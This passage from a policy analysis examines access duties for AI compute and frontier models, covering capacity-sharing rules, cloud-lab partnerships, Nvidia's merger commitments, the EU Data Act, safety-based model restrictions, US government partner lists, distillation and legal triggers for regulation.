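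Suppose a cloud company has 100 units of capacity, and customers A, B and C ask for 80, 40 and 30. The requests total 150, so pro rata sharing gives each customer two-thirds of its request. Last year A used 60 units, B used 30, and C, a growing startup, used 10.

| Sharing rule | A (needs 80) | B (needs 40) | C (needs 30) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pro rata, honest requests | 53.3 | 26.7 | 20 |
| Pro rata, C asks for 60 | 44.4 | 22.2 | 33.3 |
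| Pro rata, everyone asks for double | 53.3 | 26.7 | 20 |
| Past use | 60 | 30 | 10 |
| Past use, with 10 units set aside for newcomers | 54 | 27 | 9 |

Pro rata sharing rewards customers who exaggerate their needs. By asking for 60 units, C gets more than it needs and leaves less for A and B. Making customers pay for their whole share, used or not, would not prevent this, because C could ask for 51.4 units and get exactly the 30 it wants. If everyone doubles their requests, the shares return to what they were, but the cloud company no longer knows how much capacity its customers need, which makes it harder to decide how much to build. Customers who ask only for what they need do worst. If A and C double their requests and B does not, B's share falls from 26.7 units to 15.4.

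Past use is much harder to fake, but allocating by it favours earlier customers. C gets a third of what it needs, and a lab founded this year would have to compete for the units set aside. This is a serious drawback because a startup's needs can multiply within a year. Customers may also run pointless work now to get a bigger share later.

Both rules work worse if A is the cloud company's own AI division. The division can cheaply inflate its requests or its record, because its payments go to its own parent. A regulator would probably have to limit the division's share separately.

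The cloud company could instead raise its price until customers wanted only 100 units in total. Computing would then go to whoever would pay the most, and nobody would gain by exaggerating. But a price cap would prevent this, and without a cap the company's own division could outbid everyone.

Computing is also harder to divide than oil. A refinery that gets two-thirds of its crude can run at two-thirds of its usual rate, but a lab training a frontier model needs thousands of connected chips for months and can't plan around a share that changes every month. Pipeline regulators partly solve this problem by letting companies commit most of their capacity under long-term contracts, provided that they offer the contracts publicly and usually keep at least a tenth for shippers without one. A cloud company could do the same, with long contracts for training and a shared pool for running models.

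### Do suppliers favour their partners?

There is more evidence that cloud companies favor their partners than that they refuse to serve anyone else. The FTC staff report *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025) covers Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI, and Amazon's and Google's with Anthropic. The cloud companies had invested more than $20 billion, and the labs had agreed to spend a large part of it on their investors' clouds. Some of the labs' discounts were much larger than certain advertised ones, though staff could not compare them with the discounts other customers negotiated privately. In 2020 Microsoft announced one of the five most powerful publicly known supercomputers, which it had built "exclusively for OpenAI".

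The cloud companies also learned a lot about labs they compete with. At least one had access to its partner's model outputs and planned to train its own models on them.

FTC staff worried that a cloud company with a stake in one AI lab might limit the computing it sells to others, but they did not assess whether anyone had broken the law. Microsoft might also never have built one of its supercomputers without OpenAI as a customer. The OECD similarly worries that chip makers and cloud companies might put their own projects and preferred partners first in a shortage, though it does not document a proven case. It also points out that shortages can help small suppliers. Several smaller data-centre operators won large orders because AI companies were buying whatever capacity they could find.

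American competition law would struggle to stop a supplier from moving scarce computing power to its own model. Slawson's *Monopolization in Generative AI Market* discusses a ruling in the FTC's case against Facebook, in which the court said that a refusal to deal is unlawful only if harming competition is its "only conceivable rationale." If Microsoft took computing power away from rival labs, it could defend itself by saying that it wanted to improve its own model, even if the model barely got better.

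Slawson proposes "compute neutrality", which would require suppliers to sell computing as if they had no interest in any lab. Congress would relax the Facebook test, so that clear and convincing evidence of a predatory motive would be enough even if the supplier had other motives. Labs would have to disclose how much computing they used in training and how their models performed in tests. A regulator might then notice a company devoting large amounts of computing to a model that had stopped improving while turning away paying customers. This would be useful but weak evidence, because a lab can have good reasons to keep working on such a model.

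Fair-access rules should be easier to enforce for computing than for models. Belfield (2023) argues in *Compute and Antitrust* that computing is physical and countable, so regulators can detect breaches and order access more easily than they could with data or talent. An auditor can count the GPU-hours each customer received, whereas checking whether a model serves two customers equally well takes thousands of matched requests. Structural separation of cloud and model businesses, which Narechania and Sitaraman prefer, would reduce the need for such checks only if it also required Amazon and Google to give up their stakes in Anthropic.

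### The case for waiting

Meyers and Bourreau (2025), in *What policy interventions for a competitive AI sector?*, advise against intervening in the chip market for now. They wrote the paper for the Centre on Regulation in Europe (CERRE), a think tank, and the project's supporters included Amazon and Microsoft.

In December 2024, the European Commission concluded that Nvidia is probably dominant in GPUs for data centres. Nvidia had over 90% of that market by value, and its profit margins were rising. Its customers also find it hard to switch to another supplier, because they have written their software for CUDA, Nvidia's own programming system, and would have to rewrite it.

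But the Commission's definition of the market leaves out the chips that Google and Amazon design for their own clouds, which labs can rent instead of Nvidia's. Smaller companies such as Cerebras and Groq have also designed competing chips. Nvidia's business also depends on selling its chips widely, while some competitors keep theirs for themselves. Meyers and Bourreau therefore call a broad intervention premature and want authorities to judge particular practices on their merits.

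Later events give some support to the argument for waiting. According to the OECD, by October 2025 OpenAI had agreed with the chip company Broadcom to deploy 10 gigawatts of chips that OpenAI had designed. But few labs can afford to do that. Most labs that leave Nvidia will end up renting from Google or Amazon, which sell their own models. The argument is therefore stronger for chips than for cloud computing. Even for chips it has weakened, because Nvidia has invested in OpenAI and Anthropic and so has a reason to favor some customers over others.

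### Nvidia's promises to China

China has already imposed an access duty on AI chips. In April 2020 its market regulator, SAMR, approved Nvidia's $6.9 billion purchase of Mellanox, whose equipment lets thousands of processors work together. The European Commission had cleared the deal unconditionally, but SAMR was worried that Nvidia would use its strength in GPUs to sell Mellanox's products, or the reverse. Akin Gump's *Nvidia/Mellanox* (2020), an analysis by a law firm, puts Nvidia's share of the Chinese market for GPU accelerators at 95% to 100%. Nvidia promised to:

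- keep supplying customers on FRAND terms
- let customers buy and stockpile its products for up to a year
- avoid tying its GPUs to Mellanox's equipment
- keep its products working with those of other suppliers
- keep the GPU and networking teams apart.

SAMR kept two further conditions secret. The commitments lasted six years, and Nvidia could not ask SAMR to lift any of them before the term ended in April 2026.

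Akin Gump thought the stockpiling clause, the first of its kind in China, was partly a precaution against tighter American export rules. Those rules came in 2022 and barred Nvidia from selling its best chips to China. SAMR began investigating Nvidia's compliance in December 2024 (Fortune, 2024). In September 2025 it announced a preliminary finding that Nvidia had broken the conditions, according to JURIST's *China finds Nvidia violated antimonopoly law in preliminary probe*. SAMR did not explain how, and it left any penalty until after further investigation. Caixin Global (2025) put the possible fine at up to $2.9 billion.

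The secret conditions became an issue in Washington in December 2026, when John Moolenaar, who chairs the House Select Committee on China, said Nvidia's general counsel had revealed an agreement "not to onshore critical technology to the United States" as a condition of the purchase (House Select Committee on China, *Moolenaar*, 2026). The committee released the transcript of the interview on 7 December. *Nvidia agreed to keep key tech outside US to secure China's approval* (2026) reports that Reuters could not establish whether this was one of the two secret conditions. If Moolenaar is right, China used a competition remedy partly to keep technology out of a rival country, and secrecy hid this from the customers the remedy was supposed to protect.

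European authorities were less willing to rely on Nvidia's promises when it tried to buy Arm, whose processor designs many of Nvidia's competitors license. Nvidia offered to keep Arm neutral, but Belfield recounts that the European Commission rejected the offer as inadequate. Nvidia abandoned the $40 billion deal in 2022.

### First refusal for American buyers

Some American lawmakers want to require chip makers to favour American customers. The GAIN AI Act, which the Senate added to its annual defence bill in October 2025, covered exports of advanced chips to China and other "countries of concern". A chip maker would have had to certify that American buyers had first refusal, that none of them was still waiting, and that foreign buyers were not getting better terms. Congress left it out of the final bill that December. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, has since endorsed the general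 idea, repeatedly telling Congress that the US should have "first and most" access to Nvidia's chips, according to Bonifacic (2026), in *NVIDIA’s agreement with a Chinese regulator reportedly ran deeper than Huang’s testimony*.

The act would have given Nvidia a reason to clear its American backlog, because a single waiting startup could have held up its exports. It would not have determined whether Nvidia had to supply the startup or Microsoft first. The act also shows that access duties can conflict, since Nvidia could hardly offer Chinese customers non-discriminatory terms while giving American customers first refusal on the same chips.

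### The right to leave a cloud provider

European law has focused on helping customers leave a cloud provider rather than on requiring the provider to serve them. Under the EU's Data Act, whose cloud rules took effect in September 2025, a provider can require no more than two months' notice from a customer that wants to leave. The provider must then help the customer move, normally within 30 days, or within seven months if that is technically unfeasible. The Act limits egress fees (charges for moving data out of a cloud) to the provider's costs, and from 12 January 2027 it bans them for switching customers. A provider may still pass on the cost of moving data for a customer that uses two clouds at once.

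Meyers and Bourreau support the ban on egress fees, but technical barriers probably hinder AI developers more than the fees do. They report that OpenAI took at least 17 months to move to Microsoft's cloud. A lab that moves to a cloud with different chips may also have to rewrite its software. Common standards would help, but Meyers and Bourreau warn that imposing them could discourage cloud companies from developing new features. The right to switch also does little to help developers during a shortage if no other cloud has spare capacity.

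When the CMA concluded its own cloud inquiry in July 2025, the inquiry group recommended that the CMA consider giving Amazon and Microsoft "strategic market status", which would let it write rules of conduct for each company. That November the European Commission opened investigations into whether the two companies' clouds should count as gatekeepers under the Digital Markets Act. It also began a broader inquiry, which it expected to take about 18 months, into whether the Act's duties suit cloud computing. These inquiries deal mainly with switching, interoperability and contract terms, and much less with who should get scarce chips.

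### Publicly owned computing

Governments can also supply computing themselves. A public owner with no model of its own has no commercial reason to deny a lab access. France's competition authority sees access to public supercomputers as a way to lower barriers to entry. The EU aims to raise €20 billion for "AI gigafactories", large computing centres for training frontier models. That is far less than the value of a single private contract, Oracle's five-year, $300 billion deal to supply OpenAI with computing, which the OECD lists among the deals of September 2025.

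A public computing centre would also need a rule for sharing its capacity. Officials could judge each application on its merits, which would deal with inflated requests better than pro rata sharing does. But they could use that discretion badly, and the OECD warns that governments may end up favouring national champions or larger firms. Like other buyers, most public centres would also have to buy their chips from Nvidia and wait for delivery.

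Slawson suggests a national company to design and make chips if competition law fails. It could sell to several cloud companies to keep them competing, and refuse chips to any that did not treat labs neutrally. Unlike a rule for sharing existing capacity, this would add to supply. But one advanced chip factory costs around $10 billion and takes several years to build, so the company would not help a lab that is short of computing now. Public computing seems most useful for universities and young startups, whose needs are small enough for a government to meet, while frontier labs would still depend on private suppliers.

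## Safety and security reasons for refusing access

An access duty requires a company to serve its customers, but some models may be too dangerous to sell to everyone. In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model unusually good at hacking, and gave it only to selected organisations. The neutrality statute that Ramzanali and Rajan drafted covers which versions of a model a customer can get, so if it had been law, every toolmaker left out would have had an arguable complaint. Anthropic would have replied that wider access was unsafe. A sensible law has to accept that defence when it is true, but outsiders can seldom test it, so a lab can also use it as an excuse to keep its best model from competitors.

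### Dangerous goods and unsafe nails

Carriers have long been able to refuse some cargo. The *Nitro-Glycerine Case* (1872) arose after a crate exploded at the San Francisco office of Wells Fargo, which did not know what was inside. The U.S. Supreme Court held that the company had not been negligent. It explained that a carrier may insist on knowing what a package contains only if it has good grounds to suspect danger, and may then refuse the package if the customer won't say.

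A carrier has less freedom to refuse service on safety grounds once a regulator has set safety rules. In 2009 Union Pacific asked the Surface Transportation Board, which regulates American railways, whether it had to quote rates for hauling chlorine long distances to customers who could buy it closer to home. The Board ruled that it did, because other agencies already regulated the safety of such shipments and the railway could not substitute its own view of the risk for theirs.

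In competition law, a dominant firm can plead objective justification, meaning a good reason for conduct that would otherwise be an abuse. Google could have kept Enel's charging app off Android Auto if the app had endangered the platform's security. But European courts distrust firms that try to enforce safety themselves. In *Hilti* (1991), a maker of nail guns tried to stop customers using other companies' nails and argued that the nails were unsafe. The EU's General Court rejected the defence because Britain had officials to enforce its product safety laws, and Hilti had never asked them to act.

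Both the chlorine and the nail rulings relied on public authorities that already had safety standards. No published standard sets the level of hacking ability at which a lab should withhold a model, and the lab usually knows the most about the danger. A court would therefore have to give a model company more discretion to refuse access on safety grounds than Hilti got, at least until a regulator writes a standard.

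Ramzanali and Rajan accept that a lab may refuse to serve terrorists and criminal groups, or slow down service to an identified spammer. The exceptions in their draft cover bad customers and bad conduct, but none clearly lets a lab withhold a dangerous model from honest customers. Under the draft, Anthropic would therefore have had to argue that its restriction was not "unjust or unreasonable" discrimination.

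### Mythos Preview and Fable 5

Anthropic said it restricted access to Mythos Preview because the model was much better at hacking than earlier models. Through a programme called Project Glasswing, selected organisations used the model to secure their own software, which gave them a head start on attackers.

The research organisation Epoch AI reviewed the public evidence in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026). It found a real jump in the model's ability to exploit software flaws, about seven months ahead of the trend, but an unclear practical gain in finding them. These findings support a temporary restriction on access. A model that turns flaws into working attacks endangers everyone who is slow to install security updates. But if the trend had continued, other leading models would have reached the same level by about November, and withholding Mythos would then have protected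 far fewer people.

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, for general use sooner than that, on 9 June. According to the company's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), safeguards sent some requests to a weaker model. This is much easier to reconcile with an access duty, because Anthropic was refusing dangerous requests rather than customers, as a carrier refuses dangerous cargo. It can apply the same filter to an independent coding tool and to Claude Code, and an auditor can send matched requests through both to check that it does.

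A filter will also hinder some legitimate work. A security company testing a client's defences may send much the same requests as a criminal, so it would still want the unfiltered model. Some customers will therefore need special permission, and someone will have to decide which ones get it.

Besanson counted about twelve Glasswing partners in April. He takes the inclusion of Google and Microsoft, which he calls direct competitors in foundation models, as a sign that Anthropic chose fairly. This is weak evidence because both companies have invested in Anthropic, and Besanson writes elsewhere in the paper that Microsoft has no foundation model of its own. Anthropic and OpenAI have often included major business customers in their early-access groups, according to CNBC's *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026).

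Anthropic can reasonably defend starting with large suppliers, because repairing software that millions of people use also protects small companies, and each additional partner makes a leak more likely. Those reasons do not justify leaving out a small company whose software is just as critical, though no outsider has established whether Anthropic did so.

### The White House and the partner lists

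On 2 June, a week before Fable 5 came out, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409. The order describes a voluntary framework for "covered frontier models". Developers would give the government access to a model for up to 30 days before other "trusted partners" received it, and would work with the government to select those partners. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models are covered. The law firm Latham & Watkins noted that the order does not define "trusted partners", and that a developer would probably have to ask the government whether its model was covered, because the tests are classified.

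The order also stated that it did not authorise mandatory licensing of new models. Ten days later, the Commerce Department imposed export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5 and its companion, Mythos 5. Kerry's *The Trump administration's embargo on Anthropic's latest models scorches its hopes* (2026) recounts that the government told Anthropic to deny foreign nationals access. Anthropic then withdrew Fable 5 entirely. Axios' *The hidden risk of Trump's Anthropic crackdown* (2026) reports that the research firm Gartner called this the first time a government had blocked a model that customers were already using.

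The department lifted the controls on 30 June. Kanchwala's *Anthropic Redeploys Claude Fable 5 & Mythos 5* reports that Anthropic had added a new filter to block attempts to exploit software flaws. David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, had accused Anthropic on 13 June of releasing Fable 5 recklessly. Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies* (2026) reports that by the end of the month he was warning that limits on access would undercut America's strategy to win the AI race.

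OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request, and told officials which partners were taking part. Sam Altman, its chief executive, called this "bad news", because the company had planned an open launch. On 8 July Axios reported that the administration had approved a broad release.

CNBC reported on 17 July that the White House was taking over deciding who gets new models. One of CNBC's sources said the White House would approve companies through Gold Eagle, a new clearinghouse for software vulnerabilities. A White House official denied this, saying "decisions on timing and scope of releases rest entirely with the companies". The denial is hard to accept in full because the government forced one lab's model off the market in June, which gives competing labs a strong reason to agree to whatever officials request.

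In *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, the liberal think tank Center for American Progress argues that these steps together amount to licensing without authority from Congress. It concedes that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate, and objects mainly to the secrecy. It points out that the president could give one political party early access before an election, or hold back a model while approving one from a company his family had invested in, but it does not show that either has happened.

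The framework is still secret in the most recent accounts. The administration completed it in early August but did not plan to publish the framework, the thresholds or the list of trusted partners, according to Fortune (2026). The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House’s AI Whitelist* describes companies competing in September to join the list without knowing how to qualify. The government had shown the framework to the large labs but largely left out open-source developers, according to *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026). Small labs may therefore have to guess at rules that their largest competitors have read.

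This makes an access duty harder to enforce. If a toolmaker cannot get a new model, the lab may say the government chose the partners, while the government may say the lab did. Ramzanali and Rajan's draft protects a lab that is complying with a law, regulation, subpoena, warrant or court order. That protection does not cover voluntary government requests. Under the draft, OpenAI might have broken the law by agreeing to restrict GPT-5.6, unless it could persuade a court that the restriction was reasonable.

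Congress could solve this by letting a lab refuse access only under a written, temporary government order that excluded customers can challenge in court. The Center for American Progress likewise wants mandatory disclosure and judicial review of any restriction, and possibly a right for Congress to overrule it.

### Published reasons and a path to wider release

Besanson's remedy would apply to labs that a regulator has designated and that give some customers a more capable model than others. It does not cover a model that a lab gives to nobody. A designated lab would have to meet three conditions:

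1. It publishes its reasons for restricting access.
2. It admits everyone with a comparable legitimate need for the model, and an audit checks the list for competitors excluded on commercial grounds.
3. It publishes the technical conditions for wider release and reviews them periodically.

A restriction that meets all three conditions is presumed to be a genuine safety measure. In April, Besanson judged that Glasswing met them because Anthropic had published the restriction's purpose, admitted some competitors and promised a broad release once it had safeguards. The launch of Fable 5 two months later supports his view of the promise, but it remains doubtful whether Glasswing met the second condition.

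To decide which restrictions deserve attention, Besanson multiplies two numbers:

- **Tier gap (τ):** the difference between the restricted model's score and the generally available model's score, divided by the restricted model's score.
- **Partner exclusivity (κ):** the fraction of paying customers who cannot get the restricted model.

Scrutiny is warranted when the product of τ and κ is above 0.2 and the lab has not been transparent enough. For Mythos Preview in cybersecurity, Besanson puts τ between 0.25 and 0.40 and κ at 0.95, which gives a product between 0.24 and 0.38. But he also reports that Anthropic had more than 300,000 business customers, so if only twelve organisations had access, κ was above 0.9999.

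The correction barely changes the result for Mythos, but it exposes a weakness in the test. With any short partner list, κ is almost 1, so the outcome depends on whether τ exceeds 0.2, and τ depends on the benchmark. A lab could pick benchmarks on which its two models score similarly, so the regulator should choose them, preferably ones that resemble the work of the customers left out.

Besanson also gives a formula for when a restriction benefits society, but the printed version adds the remaining damage when it should subtract it. With the sign corrected, a restriction is worthwhile if the harm it prevents exceeds the benefits it withholds. Suppose, with invented numbers, that open release would cause $10 billion of damage and a partner programme would prevent 60% of it, or $6 billion. If the excluded customers lose $4 billion in benefits, the programme is worthwhile. Once attackers can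 get a similar model elsewhere, the programme might prevent only 20% of the damage, or $2 billion, and it should end.

That can happen quickly. In July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot unveiled Kimi K3, which CNBC said had largely caught up with Fable and GPT-5.6. The periodic review is probably the most valuable of the three conditions, because reasons that were sound in April may be out of date by the summer.

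Somebody also has to check that a lab's reasons for refusing access are true. Google's power to certify rival Android assistants raises the same problem. A lab cannot publish its best evidence if that evidence is a working attack on widely used software. Epoch AI had to rely on public material, so it could not settle how much Mythos helps in practice. A competition authority could see whom a lab had excluded but would struggle to judge the danger.

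The American government has the expertise, but it helps choose the partners, so it would be checking its own decisions. Britain's AI Security Institute tests frontier models and could offer a second opinion. In September, however, the White House wanted to review new OpenAI and Anthropic models before the institute tested them, according to *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026).

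Private auditors are another possibility. Six companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, have agreed to hire outside auditors by the end of December, according to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). The companies will choose the auditors and presumably pay them. The standards due in January cover internal controls, which may have little to do with who gets access to a model.

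Splitting the review between two bodies that had no part in choosing the partners looks more promising. A technical body with confidential access could confirm how dangerous the model is and whether a filter would be enough. A competition authority could then accept that finding and examine the partner list.

### Distillation

Distillation means training one model on another's outputs. A lab that must sell access to everyone may be selling its rivals the outputs they need to build a cheaper substitute. On 8 September 2026, three American security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation of American models, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (2026).

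Reuters reports in *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (2026) that Chinese officials had already defended distillation as a standard technique during talks in July. Distillation is indeed common and not in itself illegal, though OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms restrict its use to build competing models. An American official told Reuters that the US government considers distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap, but two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several.

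A lab may refuse a customer it suspects of distillation because it fears that a foreign power will gain dangerous abilities without the safeguards, or because it doesn't want a competitor. The foreign-adversary exception in Ramzanali and Rajan's draft would cover the six Chinese firms without proof of distillation, but the draft is unclear about whether a lab could refuse an American startup that distills its model.

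European law offers some support for refusing the startup. The *IMS Health* ruling went against firms that merely copy, and the Commission has limited the use of Google's search data to train models. A lab that has spent billions on a model has a fair claim to similar protection.

Bans on using a model's outputs to build "competing" products could be interpreted too broadly. Labs now sell coding agents and other applications, so a broad ban could cover much of what independent toolmakers do. An access law could let labs forbid the systematic collection of outputs to train a rival general-purpose model, while protecting customers whose products compete only with a lab's applications. The nitroglycerine rule is a decent guide to enforcement. A lab could demand an explanation from a customer whose requests look like distillation, and cut it off if the explanation is poor, but it could not question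 every customer.

### Weapons, surveillance and the Pentagon

A lab may accept a customer but refuse some uses of its model. Anthropic asked the Pentagon for assurances that it would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused any restrictions, and the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label meant for suppliers that could compromise military systems.

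In August 2026 a federal court in California ruled that a parallel designation under a different law was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. But on 25 September an appeals court upheld the Pentagon's designation by two votes to one. According to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), the majority accepted that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk. The Pentagon thus treats the control that lets a lab enforce limits on weapons as a reason not to trust the lab. In October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, and the ruling still stood in mid-November.

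If Anthropic had been a common carrier, it would have had trouble refusing the Pentagon any lawful use. A telephone company cannot make callers promise not to plan a lawful attack, and a railway that carries steel cannot ask the army what it will build with it. But a carrier could limit the kind of service it offered to the public, so a company that carried only parcels did not have to take cattle. A lab could likewise announce that it does not sell anyone a model for selecting targets, perhaps because the model is not reliable enough.

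That argument works better for weapons than for surveillance. A model may be able to search millions of private messages, so Anthropic objects to the purpose of the surveillance. If the surveillance were lawful, a traditional carrier would probably have to serve it, though a lab could also claim a First Amendment right not to write certain things. And if labs may define their own service, they can avoid the duty by defining that service narrowly, as Kavanaugh warned about internet providers. A law could guard against this by requiring a lab to publish its limits in advance and apply them to every customer and to its own products.

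The Pentagon had other suppliers. OpenAI signed a contract to provide AI on classified systems the day after the government moved against Anthropic, according to the Center for American Progress. Ramzanali and Rajan's draft would probably let Anthropic keep both limits if it applied them to all customers, since the draft forbids discrimination but does not specify what a lab must sell. But under a duty to serve every lawful use, the Pentagon could demand, as an ordinary customer, the terms that Anthropic refused in negotiations.

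## What should switch an access duty on and off

Anthropic could turn away Windsurf in 2025 and the Pentagon in 2026 because no access duty applied to it. A law that creates such a duty needs a trigger, a condition that starts or ends it. The duty may never help anyone if the trigger is too strict, but a trigger that is too loose burdens small companies that have no power to abuse. Lawmakers and regulators have tried five main kinds of trigger.

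| Trigger | What it measures | Who decides | How fast it works |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proven violation | What the company did | A court or regulator, after a dispute | Usually years |
| Finding of market power | The structure of the market and where it is heading | A regulator | Many months, with periodic reviews |
| Numerical threshold | Size, market share or number of rivals | Whoever collects the figures, often with a regulator's approval | As fast as the figures arrive |
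| Poor service | How the company treats particular customers | A regulator, after a customer complains | Weeks of data, then a proceeding |
| Membership of a sector | Whether the company sells a certain product | The legislature | At once, when the law takes effect |

### Proven violations and market power

American railways show how little a strict trigger can achieve. Many factories and grain elevators have access to only one railway. Under a 1980 law, a regulator can order that railway to carry a customer's wagons to a nearby junction, for a fee, and hand them to a competitor for the rest of the journey, an arrangement called reciprocal switching.

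In 1985 the regulator limited such orders to cases of anticompetitive conduct, so evidence of market power was not enough. The customer had to show that the railway had abused its power, for example by demanding unreasonable terms, and that the new route would carry a significant part of the customer's traffic. According to the Surface Transportation Board's *Eliminating Regulatory Barriers to Competition* (2026), the rule has produced no orders in 40 years. A shippers' group counted four petitions for switching, all unsuccessful and none in the past 30 years.

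Customers complained throughout, which suggests that the lack of cases was not due to good behavior by the railways. The Board believes that the test itself kept customers from bringing cases. The same shippers' group had asked for the rule, which it negotiated with the railways when the industry was in poor financial health. By the regulator's measure, no major railway earned adequate revenue 40 years ago, but five of the six that remain have recently done so in at least two years out of four. The trigger did not change as the railways' finances improved. In January 2026 the Board proposed to repeal the rule and decide each case on its facts, which would help some customers but make it harder for anyone to predict when a railway has to share.

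European telecommunications law does not require a violation. Under the European Electronic Communications Code (2018), a national regulator must first show three things about a market:

1. High and lasting barriers keep new companies out.
2. The market is not moving towards effective competition within the period under review.
3. Competition law alone cannot deal with the problem.

The regulator must then find that a company has significant market power, which means much the same as dominance, before it can impose access duties on that company. It normally has to repeat the analysis within five years and must withdraw the duties if the company no longer has that power.

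This off switch has worked fairly well. The European Commission's list of markets it considers likely to meet the three criteria shrank from 18 in 2003 to seven in 2007, four in 2014 and two in 2020. These figures weaken Zapata Sevilla's complaint that temporary telecommunications rules only expand, although regulators can still apply the test to unlisted markets, and legislators have added other kinds of rules.

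Frontier models might meet the three criteria. The cost of training keeps most companies out, and the top three suppliers' combined share of business API spending has grown. Competition law moves too slowly for a startup with five days' notice, though interim orders can help. The second criterion is the most doubtful, because the leader has changed since 2023. Even if a regulator found that the models met it, the test probably would not have helped Windsurf, because a company with 40% of the market and two strong competitors may not have been dominant.

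### Counting telephone lines and rivals' fibre

A numerical threshold avoids a long inquiry into each market. The FCC used thresholds in its *Triennial Review Remand Order* (2005) to decide where incumbents no longer had to lease high-capacity lines to competitors. For each telephone exchange, it counted the business lines and the competitors whose equipment there was connected to their own fibre.

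| What the incumbent leased | When the duty ended |
|---|---|
| DS1 loop to a customer (1.5 megabits a second) | The exchange had at least 60,000 business lines and four rivals with fibre |
| DS3 loop to a customer (45 megabits a second) | The exchange had at least 38,000 business lines and four rivals with fibre |
| DS1 link between exchanges | Each exchange had at least 38,000 business lines or four rivals with fibre |
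| DS3 link between exchanges | Each exchange had at least 24,000 business lines or three rivals with fibre |

The thresholds are lower for DS3 lines because a larger line brings in more revenue, so a competitor can afford to lay its own fibre in a smaller market. They are stricter for loops because fibre between two exchanges can carry many customers' traffic, while a loop serves one building.

The FCC tested exchanges because there were too many buildings to check whether competitors could reach each one. This shortcut inevitably produced errors, since a busy exchange could pass the test while some of the buildings it served had no fibre except the incumbent's.

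The counting rules also mattered. A DS1 line counted as 24 business lines because it can carry 24 telephone calls at once, so 2,500 DS1 lines were enough to reach 60,000. An incumbent could also remove a competitor by buying it. When SBC bought AT&T later in 2005, it had to promise the FCC that it would stop counting AT&T's equipment as a rival's.

Existing customers could keep their leased DS1 and DS3 lines for a year at slightly higher prices. Once an exchange had crossed the thresholds, it stayed exempt from the duty even if every competitor later left. This gave incumbents certainty and spared the FCC from repeated counts. A permanent exemption would be a bad rule for AI models, because a company can lose its lead and regain it within two years.

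### When service falls below a set level

In 2024 the railway regulator tried a trigger that did not require misconduct. Service had deteriorated during the pandemic, and the Surface Transportation Board (2024) wanted to give customers a second railway if the first one performed badly. It set three standards, each measured over 12 weeks:

1. The railway delivers at least 70% of shipments within 24 hours of its original estimate.
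2. The average journey takes no more than 20% longer than in the same weeks of the previous year.
3. The railway completes at least 85% of local deliveries and pick-ups within a planned 12-hour window.

A customer with access to only one major railway could ask for a switching order if the railway missed any of the three standards. The Board added a limit of 25% over three years to the second standard so that it would also cover a gradual decline. The railway had to hand over the customer's performance records within seven days of a request, so the customer did not have to prove its case without them.

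The railway could defend itself by showing that the cause was, for example, a natural disaster or a sudden rise of more than 20% in the customer's traffic. A staff shortage caused by the railway's own job cuts was not, by itself, an excuse. The same principle would be useful for AI. A lab that ran out of capacity because it had moved chips to its own coding agent could not use the shortage as an excuse for cutting off a competing tool.

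An order lasted three to five years. It then renewed automatically unless the railway asked for release and showed that it had met all three standards in the most recent 12 weeks. The Board had first proposed 24 weeks. Under the shorter test, a railway could perform badly for most of a three-year order and still be released if it improved at the end.

The rule never produced an order. Several railways challenged it, and the Seventh Circuit struck it down in July 2025 in *Grand Trunk Corporation v. Surface Transportation Board*. The 1980 law allows switching orders that are "practicable and in the public interest". Relying on older decisions, the court held that this phrase requires the Board to find the existing service inadequate first. But the Board had said that its standards "do not define what constitutes adequate rail service". A railway that missed a standard might therefore still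 have been providing adequate service, and none of the defences let it prove this. It could also face an order after it had fixed the problem.

A service trigger can survive this ruling if its required service levels match the statute. Congress could write those levels into the law, or state that missing them counts as inadequate service. The court's point about problems that the railway has already fixed is harder to answer. The Board had refused to require a continuing problem because it thought this would defeat the rule's purpose. That concern is understandable, because a lab could restore a toolmaker's service as soon as the complaint arrived and degrade it again later. But a three-year order is a heavy response to a three-month lapse unless the lapse is likely to recur.

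The 12-week measuring period would also be too long for AI. Windsurf regained direct access to Claude about six weeks after announcing the cut-off, so the dispute would have ended before the measuring period was over.

### Triggers in the AI proposals

Besanson proposes that authorities designate a provider when it meets four criteria together, because any one of them alone would catch too many companies. The scores run from 0 to 1:

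1. Dependence is above 0.5, meaning that more than half of the quality of the applications built on the model comes from the AI service.
2. Vertical integration is above 0.5, based on how many competing products the provider owns and how many people they reach.
3. The measured gap in quality of service is above 0.1, or the provider restricts a much better model to a few customers without adequate transparency.
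4. Switching cost is above 0.5.

He judges that Google and OpenAI meet all four criteria. He would monitor Microsoft, as well as Anthropic's coding business, which he says meets every criterion except a measured quality gap.

The combination is sensible, but the scores are not ready for use. Nobody had systematically measured the quality gaps at Google or OpenAI, so Besanson used figures that he attributes to his model. Anthropic's coding business scores exactly 0.50 for integration, but the criterion requires more than 0.5, so the business meets two criteria, not three. Besanson says his risk rankings hold for switching costs anywhere between 0.3 and 0.9. Even if they do, a company whose switching costs score 0.5 or less does not meet the fourth criterion. The dependence and switching scores are his own judgements, and a company could reasonably ask a court why its score was 0.55 and not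 0.45.

Besanson's integration score is also relative to the most integrated provider, which is Google. If Google bought more products, its competitors' scores could fall even if they hadn't changed. A regulator would do better to use the raw evidence he suggests collecting, such as developer surveys, contract lengths and the number of people who use a provider's own applications.

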